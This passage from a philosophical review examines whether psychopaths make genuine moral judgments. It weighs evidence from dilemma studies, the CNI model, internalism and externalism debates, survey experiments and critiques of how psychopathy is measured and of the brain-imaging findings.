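Results varied widely between studies, and even these small averages may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Studies that reported the two types of dilemma separately found correlations of only 0.06 for personal dilemmas and 0.09 for impersonal ones. Again, the effect was not larger for personal dilemmas, where weak emotion should matter most.

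The analysis is good evidence that people with psychopathic traits do not have a drastically different view of right and wrong. It is much weaker evidence about psychopaths in the strict sense, because only two of the dilemma studies, those by Cima's and Koenigs's groups, used the PCL-R, and they contributed just 80 men. Marshall and colleagues found no reliable difference between prisoners and other samples, but with so few prisoners they could easily have missed one.

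### Three ways to reach the same answer

In the footbridge case, a person might sacrifice the stranger because he cares a lot about saving lives, because he cares little about the norm against killing, or because he is quick to act. His answer to that one case can't distinguish these explanations. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model to separate them, using four versions of each dilemma.

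In one example, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a drug that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other. In the other two versions, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus, and again it is either deadly or only causes cramps. A norm against killing forbids giving her the drug, and a norm of care requires sending her home.

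The model describes a person's answers with three probabilities:

- C is the probability that she answers according to the consequences.
- N is the probability that, if she doesn't, she answers according to the norm.
- I is the probability that, if she does neither, she prefers to do nothing.

She can therefore endorse a forbidden act with good results in two ways. Either the consequences decide her answer, or neither they nor the norm do and she leans towards acting. The probability that she endorses it is

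C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Suppose that a person's C is 0.2, N is 0.6 and I is 0.5. The probability that she acts is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.36. If N falls to 0.3, the probability rises to 0.48, although she cares no more about outcomes than before. It would also rise to 0.48 if, instead, C rose to 0.35 or I fell to 0.125. The table shows how often each of these invented people would act in all four versions.

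| Action | Original person | Cares less about norms | Cares more about outcomes | Readier to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug to stop a deadly virus | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Give the fatal drug to prevent cramps | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Send her home, risking cramps in others | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Send her home, risking deaths | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

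In traditional dilemmas, like the one in the top row, the last three people look identical. In the second row, the one who cares about outcomes stands out because she rarely kills a student to spare others stomach cramps. In the third row, the person who disregards norms is less likely than the original person to save the student, which distinguishes that person from the one who simply likes to act.

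Luke and colleagues used the model in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, and registered their predictions and analyses in advance. Participants with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, and this link was specific to the interpersonal and emotional traits. Psychopathy was not reliably related to concern for consequences or to a preference for inaction.

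Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Zuzanna Farny later tested 702 Poles with several psychopathy questionnaires, as Dolan (2023) reports in *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions*. On every scale, people with higher scores tended to be less sensitive to norms. On most scales, they also tended to be more ready to act, which Luke's group hadn't found. The model measures this readiness less reliably than it measures sensitivity to consequences or norms. When the same people retook the test a month later, their two scores for inaction correlated at only 0.41, compared with 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms.

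In both studies, psychopathic traits were largely unrelated to concern for consequences. The exception in the Polish data was fearless dominance, a bold and socially confident style, which was associated with greater concern. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* found another exception. Students with impulsive and antisocial traits were more likely to choose the best overall outcome as well as less likely to reject harm, whereas those with callous traits were only less likely to reject harm.

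Most of this evidence makes it unlikely that psychopaths push the stranger because they reason more coolly about everyone's welfare. Nichols can explain their weak sensitivity to norms, because his theory holds that rules against harm get their special standing from feeling. But Kennett can also explain it, as a lack of concern for the reasons behind the norms. The model can't show which explanation is right, because it describes patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts or feelings that produce those answers.

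### Judging threats

If psychopaths lack a particular feeling, they may judge badly only when a judgment depends on it. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, point out that most experiments ask about physical harm, which everybody learns not to inflict, while fewer explicit rules cover causing fear. They quote a sex offender who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been frightened himself "and it wasn't unpleasant".

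In the first study, 40 people rated how acceptable it would be to say things such as "You better watch your back" to someone. Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening remarks more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), but on a separate questionnaire they gave physical harm about as much weight as the others did. They were also less likely to say the remarks would frighten them, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the correlation.

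Because the two questionnaires differed in other ways, Cardinale and Marsh then wrote eight new dilemmas, each in four versions in which the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. One dilemma was about being mocked by a passer-by in a park. Psychopathic traits again affected judgments about fear, but barely affected those about physical harm. In a third study, judgments about fear predicted how often people with psychopathic traits said they used aggression to get what they wanted.

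This pattern fits sentimentalism because it links a specific emotional deficit to a specific moral one. A rationalist like May could answer that someone who doesn't realise how unpleasant a threat is lacks a relevant fact, and may still reason well from the facts he has. Neither view could easily explain psychopaths who fully understood the victim's fear and still thought it acceptable to cause. However, the first two samples had about 40 people each, and no study in the series tested prisoners.

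### Whether psychopaths act against their own judgment

The psychopaths in Cima and colleagues' Dutch study had been convicted of crimes such as murder, theft and sexual offences, yet they gave much the same answers to the dilemmas as law-abiding men. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, and this has become a popular summary of the evidence. It suggests a gap between judgment and action, and Marshall and colleagues consider something like that gap the simplest explanation of their own results.

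The other offenders, whose crimes were just as serious, also gave normal answers, so the combination of normal answers and terrible conduct can't show anything peculiar to psychopaths. The men also weren't asked whether their own crimes were wrong, and a person with ordinary views about runaway trains may still think that his victim deserved what he got.

The wording of the questions further weakens the conclusion. Participants were asked "Would you push him?", which is about what they would do, not what is right. If a violent man says he wouldn't push, and we doubt him, we have found a gap between what he says he would do and what he does. Cima and colleagues did ask separately how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, partly to check for lying. But anyone who wanted to make a good impression would say that both are very important.

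Psychopaths may simply be good at giving the answers people expect. Marshall and colleagues recall an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". In favour of Cima's reading, dilemmas have no official answers, so it is hard to know what would please an experimenter, though anybody can guess that pushing a stranger off a bridge looks bad. The evidence about threats fits the idea that psychopaths rely on familiar rules and do worse where there are fewer of them. But they don't seem to be perfect mimics, since online workers with psychopathic traits also had unusual beliefs about what society would accept.

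Sentimentalists and rationalists can both explain the evidence from brain scans. Cima and colleagues cite research on psychopaths outside prison who judged dilemmas normally, but with less activity than other people in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and more in a region associated with conscious reasoning. A sentimentalist may say that these people were working out what others would think. A rationalist may say that they were reasoning their way to a moral verdict, as rationalists think moral judgment requires. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether the participants were predicting other people's opinions or forming their own.

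If psychopaths do judge sincerely, we still need to explain why their judgments have so little effect on how they act. Glenn and colleagues suggest that psychopaths have a weak moral identity, meaning that being honest, fair or kind is not an important part of how they see themselves. In online samples of 204 and 221 people, those with more psychopathic traits identified much less with such qualities, but no less overall with practical ones such as being logical or funny. Another 214 people also answered dilemmas, and their answers did not explain the link between psychopathic traits and weak moral identity.

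This explains less than it seems to. A questionnaire about whether people care about being kind overlaps with one about whether they are callous, so a strong correlation between them is unsurprising. The researchers also didn't observe anyone's behaviour, so they couldn't test whether a weak moral identity leads people to ignore their own moral judgments.

As Glenn and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary people also often do what they think they shouldn't. A man who is slightly reluctant to rob a petrol station, but wants the money more, acts against his judgment without being an amoralist. We can't tell from his answers to dilemmas or his criminal record whether he felt that reluctance.

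## Whether unmoved moral talk expresses moral judgment

If the petrol station robber says that robbery is wrong but feels no reluctance to rob, externalists can accept that he judges robbery to be wrong, while internalists have to deny it. In a poll of 102 metaethicists that Björnsson and colleagues cite, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism, 37 accepted or leaned towards externalism, and the rest took neither side.

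### Brink's amoralist

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Brink made the amoralist the standard objection to internalism. Brink's amoralist accepts that morality requires something of him and asks why he should care. One of Brink's examples is Uriah Heep, the scheming clerk in *David Copperfield*. We seem to have no trouble understanding such people, so Brink concludes that the meaning of "wrong" can't guarantee that everyone who sincerely uses the word is moved to act accordingly.

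The philosopher R. M. Hare (not the psychologist who devised the checklist) had already described how people can use moral words without making a moral judgment. A lapsed Catholic who tells a guest that one ought not to eat meat on Good Friday may mean only that her family's church forbids it. She is using "ought" in inverted commas. Smith thinks amoralists use moral words in the same way, and that they try to make moral judgments but fail.

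Smith supports this with the example of a man blind from birth who wears a machine that lets him feel the colours of things through his skin. He calls the sky blue and grass green as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers would still deny that he has the concept of blue, because he has never had the experience of seeing it. His reliable use of the word doesn't settle whether he has the concept, and the same is true of the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong". This is a fair reply to Brink, but it leaves open whether internalism is true.

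Smith also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about amoralists. When a good person changes her mind about which party it is right to vote for, she normally becomes motivated to vote for the other one. Internalists can explain this directly. Externalists have to say that she already wanted to do whatever is right, and that her new belief changed what she thinks that is. Smith calls such a desire a fetish, because good people care about their friends and children for their own sake. But Sinclair, faced with a sobbing stranger, apparently wanted to do the right thing whatever it turned out to be, and few people would call that a fetish. An externalist can also say that good people both care about others for their own sake and want to do what is right.

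### Signs that psychopaths don't mean it

An internalist needs evidence besides psychopaths' indifference to show that they use moral words in inverted commas. Cleckley thought he had seen such evidence in the patient he called colour-blind. Sackris quotes Cleckley's remark that the man could "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", and had no way of finding out that he didn't. On this description the patient isn't knowingly pretending to believe something, as a liar would be, because he doesn't know what he is missing.

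Kennett and Fine (2008), in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, point to several other signs. Psychopaths say odd things, their thoughts often don't fit together, and they exempt themselves from rules they apply to everyone else. In one of Robert Hare's examples, a thief said he had never committed a violent offence but had once had to kill someone. Someone who fully grasps a concept should draw the obvious inferences from it, and the thief seems not to have inferred that the killing was a violent offence.

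The inference he missed was about "violence", an ordinary word. If he uses ordinary words this loosely, he may have a general problem with thinking, as Kennett believes, but that doesn't show that he uses moral words in a special, second-hand sense. He may also have been making an excuse when he said he "had" to kill. Self-exemption is ambiguous too. A man who is outraged when somebody cheats him, but cheats others without a thought, may not understand that "wrong" applies to everybody, or he may be a hypocrite, and hypocrites usually know what they are condemning.

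Ayob (2012), in *Psychopathy*, relies on apologies instead. She thinks that psychopaths' normal answers to trolley problems are weak evidence that they can make moral judgments, but that their inability to apologise sincerely is strong evidence of a serious impairment. Apologies are better evidence in one respect, because they concern something the person has actually done. But a sincere apology normally expresses regret, so a person who thought he had acted wrongly but wasn't sorry couldn't give one. The two sides disagree about whether such a person could exist.

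Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, suggests that psychopaths may resemble some people with damage to the right side of the brain, who see the lines and colours in a painting but can't see that it depicts a tree. Denham imagines teaching such a person to work out what a picture shows by looking up the positions of its lines in an enormous rule book. The person would reach the same answers as other people by a completely different route. Similarly, most of us see directly that an act is cruel, while a psychopath might have to infer it from general rules.

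Denham uses the comparison to support internalism, because she thinks people who see cruelty directly are moved by what they see. The comparison may well describe how psychopaths think. But the man with the rule book believes that the painting shows a tree, even though he has never seen it as one. If psychopaths are like him, they have moral beliefs and only lack the usual way of forming them.

### Beliefs that outlast motivation

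Damasio's patient Elliot is a better candidate for an amoralist than most psychopaths, because nobody doubts that he once made ordinary moral judgments. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social and moral knowledge in 1991, he did about as well as healthy people at finding ways out of awkward situations, predicting the consequences of people's actions and reasoning about moral dilemmas, even though he was managing his own life badly.

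Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, explains how people with this damage could keep their moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them. In her model, people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. The region also lies on the path by which moral thoughts trigger emotion and motivation. Damage in early childhood therefore stops people from learning morality, while damage in adulthood leaves what they have learned but cuts its connection to action. Roskies compares people injured as adults with people who have damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. People with hippocampal damage keep their old memories, and nobody doubts that they believe what they remember.

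Michael Cholbi, an internalist, denies that the patients' answers show moral belief. Anyone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong, selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong. Perhaps the patients reason well only in this hypothetical way. Roskies replies that they could not then answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" as other people do, because answering yes requires an unconditional premise, such as that enslaving people is wrong.

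That works against Cholbi, who concedes that the patients aren't speaking in inverted commas. An internalist who doesn't concede this can supply another premise without an "if", namely that most people think slavery is wrong. The patients' history is a better answer to this internalist. Elliot presumably believed that slavery was wrong before his operation, and no account of the damage suggests that it destroys earlier knowledge. It would be strange if surgery had turned his belief into a report of other people's beliefs without his noticing.

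Cholbi also doubts that the patients are reliable about their own beliefs, because they have trouble understanding other people's minds. According to Roskies, the evidence for this trouble is a test on social blunders, in which participants judge how a tactless remark would make somebody feel. The same patients performed normally on standard tests of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. So they have trouble with emotions, but apparently not with the idea of belief.

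The philosopher Jasser notes that Roskies has to show both that these patients make moral judgments and that they lack moral motivation. The evidence for the lack of motivation is weaker. Roskies cites the patients' bad conduct and their lack of bodily response to socially significant stimuli. But people who behave badly may have some motivation to behave better, and a person can be concerned without a bodily response such as sweating. According to Roskies, one of Kennett and Fine's replies is that the patients are motivated.

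They also argue that internalism is mainly about the judgments a person makes when deciding what to do in her present situation. Saver and Damasio asked Elliot about imaginary ones. Damasio recalls that in one session Elliot listed many sensible options, then said he still wouldn't know what to do. If Elliot never concluded that he himself ought to do something now, his case doesn't show that a person can reach that conclusion and be unmoved by it. In a later rejoinder, *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, Kennett and Fine maintain that none of the evidence Roskies cites undermines internalism.

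This is a good defence, but it narrows internalism. "Slavery is wrong" is a moral judgment if anything is, and on this defence a person may make it sincerely and be completely unmoved. Gerrans and Kennett protect more of internalism by arguing that moral judgment requires moral agency, which requires mental time travel. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, a reply to them, rejects the first claim as implausible. Someone left unable to run his own life by an injury can surely still have an opinion about whether a war is unjust.

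Even if Roskies is right about both judgment and motivation, her evidence doesn't refute Smith's practicality requirement, which allows for unmoved people who are practically irrational. A man who can't plan his week and keeps choosing from a losing deck of cards is a clear example. Roskies thinks that internalists can avoid her evidence only by weakening their thesis until it is uninteresting. But Smith's version is still substantive, because it rules out rational amoralists. To refute it, she would need a patient whose injury had removed his moral motivation but left the rest of his practical reason intact.

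### Looking for moral judgment without assuming motivation

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a moral judgment, and most tests for one favour one side from the start. Cholbi says that a person doesn't believe something unless she behaves as people who believe it characteristically do. Roskies points out that this assumes internalism if "characteristically" means "always", but if it means "usually", the patients she discusses may be exceptions.

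Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, asks whether psychopaths' moral judgments express their own view of what there is reason to do or defer to other people's. He concludes that they defer, because psychopaths say much the same things as everyone else but plainly give no weight to other people's welfare, or even to "the rules" they cite, when they decide what to do. This reasoning treats influence on a person's decisions as the mark of his own moral view, which an externalist would reject. Deference can also be sincere, as when a new convert relies entirely on a priest to tell her which acts are sins and believes what he says.

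Externalists can beg the question just as easily. If they count anyone who gives the usual answers and reasons sensibly from them as making moral judgments, they have already assumed that moral judgment doesn't require motivation.

Kumar tries to avoid the dispute over internalism by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not people have a good definition of it. People once classed whales as fish because they live in the sea. Biologists corrected them by studying clear examples of fish, finding out which properties go together and why, and then examining the whale, rather than by asking what people meant by "fish". Kumar proposes to study the moral judgments of ordinary adults in the same way. He takes their typical features to be seriousness, generality, independence of authority and objectivity. Since motivation isn't on the list, researchers can look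 for these features in psychopaths without first deciding whether internalism is true.

Kumar finds that psychopaths' verdicts only partly have the features of moral judgment, so he calls them "proto moral judgments". If he is right, externalists can't use psychopaths as examples of people who make full moral judgments without motivation, and internalists are wrong to say, as they have tended to, that psychopaths make no moral judgments at all. Psychopaths therefore neither refute internalism nor support it. Motivation doesn't seem to vary in proportion to judgment, so an internalist probably can't claim psychopaths as support by arguing that half a judgment should bring half the motivation. Two people can be equally sure that secret government surveillance is wrong, though one is an activist and the other does very little about it.

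Kumar's verdict depends on evidence that psychopaths have trouble with the moral/conventional distinction, which later studies have only partly confirmed. If psychopaths do have the whole cluster of features, they are full moral judges by his own criterion, and those who were completely unmoved would be evidence against the simple form of internalism. The same applies to patients like Elliot, who can draw the distinction as far as Roskies knows. By Kumar's test, they may be better candidates for genuine amoralists than psychopaths are.

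Kumar's method is also less neutral than it looks. In ordinary people, some motivation accompanies moral judgment very regularly, perhaps as regularly as anything on his list of typical features. Leaving motivation off the list favours externalism. Adding it doesn't help internalists, because Kumar allows a moral judgment to lack a typical feature, which would make strict internalism false before any psychopath was tested.

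Björnsson and colleagues mention a possibility more favorable to internalists, that the core function of moral judgment is to motivate, as a matter of psychological fact rather than meaning. Motivation would then help explain why the other features go together. Even this wouldn't establish a necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation in every case, because a judgment could fail to motivate and still be a moral judgment, just as a heart that has stopped pumping blood is still a heart.

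### What ordinary speakers allow

If the dispute is about what "moral judgment" means, ordinary speakers may help resolve it. After Nichols's survey, researchers ran others to find out whether people who credit a psychopath with moral beliefs mean only inverted-commas beliefs. Björnsson and colleagues rewrote their story about Anna and the two phones so that she is not a psychopath but calls things "morally wrong" solely because most people in her society do. She is again entirely unmoved. The table compares the share of "yes" answers to each question.

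| Question about Anna's choice of phone | Anna is a psychopath | Anna only follows others' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Does she understand that it is wrong? | 76% | 51% |
| Does she believe that it is wrong? | 46% | 45% |
| Does she herself think that it is wrong? | 49% | 20% |

The middle row weakens the externalists' case. Nearly half of the respondents said that Anna believes her choice is wrong even when the story said explicitly that she was only repeating other people's classifications. People evidently use "believes" loosely, so their willingness to say that a psychopath has moral beliefs is weak evidence that psychopaths have them.

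The bottom row fits internalism less well. Respondents were much more willing to say that the psychopath herself thinks her choice is wrong than to say this of the woman who follows others' usage. Many of them therefore don't seem to regard a psychopath's moral talk as mere repetition. But the answers may depend on language. When Björnsson and colleagues gave the story about the psychopath to 77 people in Sweden, only 32% said that she herself thinks her choice is wrong.

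Strandberg and Björklund varied the reason for Anna's indifference to a famine. When they gave no reason, 76% of respondents accepted that she could think herself morally required to give. The share was 60% when she was apathetic, and 79% both when she was deeply depressed and when she was healthy. If people's concept of moral judgment contained a condition like Smith's, they should have been much more willing to accept this of the depressed woman than of the healthy one. In a follow-up, 81% accepted that there could be a society in which people think some acts are morally required but nobody is ever motivated to do them.

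The psychopath's story was the only one in which most people denied that the character made a moral judgment. About half of those who had studied some philosophy accepted that the psychopath made one, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. Since the same people mostly accepted unmotivated judgments in the other stories, lack of motivation can't be why they rejected the psychopath's. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that these people thought a person who can't empathise can't make moral judgments. If so, their answers reflect a sentimentalist view of moral judgment and don't support internalism.

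### Testing for attitudes that are hard to fake

Surveys can't reveal what psychopaths themselves think, and psychopaths lie, so their own statements are suspect. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes an attempt to avoid both problems by drawing on research on implicit bias. Many people sincerely endorse racial equality but still automatically associate some groups with bad things. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators looked for a similar automatic association between wrongdoing and badness.

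The study used a sequential priming task, in which one word appears just before another and affects how people respond to it. If someone has a negative implicit attitude towards murder, seeing "murder" should make their next response more negative. A statistical procedure then separates this automatic effect from deliberate control. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the expected effect. In those high in psychopathy, it was much weaker or absent for moral wrongs, but normal for things that are bad without being immoral. Each response takes less than a second, so it would be very hard to fake.

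Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths state moral rules without appreciating them, and that their moral talk is in effect in inverted commas, reporting what other people call wrong. The most impressive part of the result is that the prisoners responded normally to other bad things, so they weren't simply slow, bored or unresponsive to everything unpleasant. Sinnott-Armstrong had also worked on the 2012 study that found too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

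Sinnott-Armstrong's own comparison with implicit bias counts against his conclusion. When a woman who sincerely supports equality turns out to have an automatic bias, we still say that she believes in equality, even though her reactions don't match her convictions. By the same reasoning, a psychopath with no automatic reaction to "murder" might still believe that murder is wrong. To rule this out, Sinnott-Armstrong has to hold that a quick negative reaction is part of moral judgment. That comes close to assuming sentimentalism, though it doesn't assume internalism, since a reaction to a word need not move anyone to act.

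The task could still be useful in the dispute over Elliot. If patients like him had normal implicit attitudes but were still unmoved, internalists would find it much harder to say that the patients had lost their moral beliefs. If the attitudes had disappeared along with the motivation, Roskies would have to rely on what the patients say and how they reason.

### Internalism and rationalism can come apart

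Smith is both an internalist and a rationalist, but Prinz shows that one can be an internalist without being a rationalist. He thinks that moral judgments contain emotions, and emotions move people, so his sentimentalism commits him to internalism. If it turned out that nobody can judge an act wrong and be wholly unmoved, that would fit Prinz's view as well as Smith's.

A rationalist can also be an externalist. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that moral requirements always give people reasons to act, but that someone can recognise a requirement and not be motivated to follow it. On this view, the unmoved psychopath still has a reason to act, even though he fails to respond to it. He also doesn't undermine the psychological claim that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. A man who felt nothing for his victims but still reached sound moral verdicts would be a problem for sentimentalists, whether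 or not he acted on those verdicts.

Sentimentalists can be externalists as well, if they think that feeling matters mainly in childhood. Roskies's patients would then be no surprise to them.

A critic can't use the same psychopath against both of Smith's views. A counterexample to the practicality requirement has to make genuine moral judgments, but Nichols's argument against the psychological claim requires someone who can't make them.

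## Whether psychopathy is one condition, measured well enough to test a theory

Nichols, Maibom and Kennett disagree about what is wrong with psychopaths, but all assume that psychopaths have something in common besides the diagnosis. Sceptics deny this, arguing that the PCL-R groups together people with quite different problems, that bad conduct is among its criteria, and that decades of research have found no impairment that psychopaths reliably share. If they are right, the question of whether psychopaths lack feeling or reason has no single answer, because the impairment may differ from one psychopath to another.

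### What a score of 30 leaves open

A man with normal empathy and remorse scores 0 on the two items for lacking them. He can still score 2 on each of the other 18, for a total of 36, which is well above the cut-off. Two more items, shallow feeling and failure to accept responsibility, concern emotion. Someone who scored 0 on all four could still reach 32 and count as a psychopath without any of the emotional deficits that matter to sentimentalists.

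Two people who score 30 may also have little in common. Each must score above 0 on at least 15 of the 20 items, so they may share as few as 10. There may be no trait that both definitely have. If each has ten traits definitely and the other ten partly, one person's definite traits can be the other's partial ones.

Such extremes are probably rare, because the traits tend to occur together. In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied 811 American prisoners. Their group's raters agree almost perfectly when scoring the same man, and the internal consistency of the items was 0.81, which psychologists usually regard as good. But on a 20-item scale, that requires an average correlation of only about 0.18 between items. Raters can agree about how many of the traits a man has even if the traits don't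 form a single condition.

Choosing another measure doesn't avoid the problem. Kennealy, Skeem and Lilienfeld point out in *Clarifying Conceptions Underlying Adult Psychopathy Measures* (2020) that the PCL-R and a leading questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, are both supposed to measure psychopathy but seem to emphasise different conceptions of it.

### Primary and secondary psychopathy

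In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman distinguished two kinds of psychopath. Primary psychopaths have little anxiety and score high on Factor 1. They manipulate people, and their violence is more likely to be planned. Secondary psychopaths are anxious and impulsive, and tend to lash out when provoked. Karpman thought their emotions were disturbed rather than weak, and that psychotherapy could help them. Several studies have found that secondary psychopaths are more violent than primary ones. In one, they also paid a good deal of attention to emotional faces, but primary psychopaths did not.

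Blair's theory is about people who respond weakly to others' suffering, so it fits primary psychopaths much better than secondary ones. A man who stabs someone over an insult and is then tormented by what he did needs a different explanation from a callous swindler, even if both get the same psychopathy score.

Mixing primary and secondary psychopaths in one sample can produce results that are true of neither group. Suppose primary psychopaths score one standard deviation below other people on a test of empathy, and secondary psychopaths score the same as other people. A sample with equal numbers of each will average half a standard deviation below, and the researchers will report that psychopaths have a moderate deficit. Another laboratory, with one primary psychopath for every four secondary ones, will find a deficit of only 0.2 standard deviations. This could partly explain why experiments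 on psychopaths' moral judgments so often conflict.

However, the distinction doesn't always predict the results it should. Maibom knew of only one study in which psychopaths reported reduced concern for others, and it found this in secondary psychopaths, who are supposed to have more normal emotions, though they may have been hostile rather than unfeeling. The evidence that anxious and unanxious psychopaths judge sacrificial dilemmas differently is also weak. Researchers can use subtypes to explain almost any conflict between results after the fact, so they need to show that separating the two kinds in advance makes results more consistent.

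### Callous people and impulsive people

Maibom and Kennett both rely on evidence that psychopaths make bad decisions. But poor planning is associated with Factor 2, while callousness belongs to Factor 1. Since the cut-off requires points from both factors, a group of psychopaths will usually be more impulsive and more callous than the comparison group.

Suppose each point on Factor 2 lowers a prisoner's score on a planning test by one point, and Factor 1 makes no difference. A callous prisoner and a kind one with the same Factor 2 score would then do equally well. But if psychopaths average 17 on Factor 2 and other prisoners average 9, the psychopaths will average eight points lower on the test, and it will look as if callousness makes people plan badly.

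Rodriguez's group avoided this problem by examining each set of traits while holding the others constant. They tested executive function, the skills people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a first response. The table shows which traits went with reliably better or worse performance.

| Traits | Producing words quickly | Holding back a habitual response | Explaining proverbs | Planning moves in a puzzle |
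|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charm, lying and manipulation | Better | Better | Better | No link |
| Callousness and shallow emotion | No link | No link | No link | No link |
| Impulsivity and irresponsibility | No link | No link | No link | No link |
| Early behaviour problems and varied crimes | No link | Worse | Worse | No link |

Men with higher overall Factor 1 scores did better on the verbal tasks, but the advantage came from the manipulative traits. More callous men did slightly worse with words and proverbs, though the difference was not reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. So the study suggests that callousness has little to do with performance on these tasks, and it gives no reason to think that callous people reason especially well. All the effects were small. Together with age, the traits accounted for only 1% to 7% of the variation in performance.

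Other evidence links callousness to worse performance on some cognitive tests. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* tested 214 men. More impulsive and irresponsible men spent less time thinking before they began a planning task, as one would expect. But men with more of the emotional traits used less efficient strategies in a test of spatial memory. In Smith and Lilienfeld's pooled data, poor response modulation was also associated with both groups of traits.

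Maibom's explanation could therefore still be right, but showing that psychopaths do worse than other people on average isn't enough to support it. Kennett's argument is more vulnerable. Her evidence that psychopaths don't grasp ends is largely that they lack coherent long-term goals, but that lack is a Factor 2 item and may have nothing to do with why some of them are callous.

### A diagnosis that includes bad conduct

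Saying that a man committed crimes because he is a psychopath explains little if a rater diagnosed him partly because of those crimes. Juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal career add points to a PCL-R score. Criminal records may also affect scores on the emotional items, since a rater who reads that a man seriously injured a petrol station attendant for beer money may well conclude that he lacks empathy.

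This makes two steps of the argument from psychopathy less informative than they look. Psychopaths behave badly and seem unfeeling, but raters selected them for both traits, so finding the two together doesn't show that one causes the other. To test that, researchers also need people who feel just as little for others but behave well, and the PCL-R tends to leave them out.

Some research on psychopaths is informative despite the circularity. A doctor can pick out patients by their cough and then discover that they have an infection, because the test for the infection doesn't depend on the cough. Similarly, no rater used sweating to diagnose the psychopaths, so it's informative that they sweat less at pictures of crying faces.

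### Selective reading

Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths think philosophers have systematically misinterpreted or simplified research on psychopathy, perhaps because they followed social scientists who had already done so. In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), they examine how philosophers use case studies, the moral/conventional task, experiments on learned fear and tests of recognising emotion in faces. They criticise arguments that psychopaths aren't morally responsible, but philosophers debating rationalism rely on much of the same evidence.

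Their warning applies most clearly to case studies. Hare's petrol station robber is memorable because he is extreme, and a writer who wanted a careful, patient psychopath could find one instead. Blair's 1995 study has also had far more influence than six failures on a test justify. But sceptics can be selective too, as Sackris was when he counted failed replications of that study.

Reviews of research on psychopaths' brains underreport null results. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) collected 791 results from 38 studies of brain structure, and about 64% showed no significant difference or correlation. In 45 reviews of the research, only 9% of the reported results were null. Someone who read only the reviews would think that psychopaths' brains differ from other people's almost everywhere scientists have looked.

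The remaining 36% of results is still much more than the about 5% expected by chance. But a single study contributed 130 of the 284 positive results, and journals prefer to publish positive findings. Larsen adds in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that drug use, medication or head injuries might explain the differences that studies do find.

### Brain scans that disagree

Studies of brain activity are no more consistent. In 2019, Timm Poeppl and colleagues pooled earlier scans and found that psychopathy was associated with less activity in the right amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, then pooled 25 studies and replicated none of these findings. They instead found more activity in the right amygdala and one of the prefrontal regions. According to Sackris, the two analyses shared 16 publications.

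Much of the disagreement may come from differences in method. The 2019 analysis pooled individual peaks of brain activity, so a study that reported many peaks could dominate the result. In Deming and Koenigs's collection, Meffert's experiment with films of touching hands supplied 109 of the 460 peaks. They limited its influence by pooling whole comparisons instead of single peaks and giving larger studies more weight. But they also had to leave out 68 studies that examined only regions chosen in advance, so their analysis doesn't cover the whole literature either.

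The dispute continued. In *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (2021), Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, including Poeppl, pooled studies related to moral thinking and reproduced effects in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. But a 2022 review by Deming, Koenigs and a colleague, which Sackris quotes, found that most studies showed no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala.

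These conflicts count against Blair's claim that psychopathy is a disorder of the amygdala. They matter less for the philosophical argument, which requires a difference in what people feel or how they reason. Such a difference need not show up in the same brain region every time.

### Whether there is a moral faculty to damage

Sackris thinks scientists keep failing to find psychopaths' moral impairment because they are looking for something that couldn't exist. His argument runs as follows:

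1. If psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired while their general reasoning is intact, people must have a moral faculty, or a set of purely moral emotions, that can be damaged separately.
2. There is probably no such faculty or set of emotions.
3. So psychopaths probably don't have an impairment of this kind.

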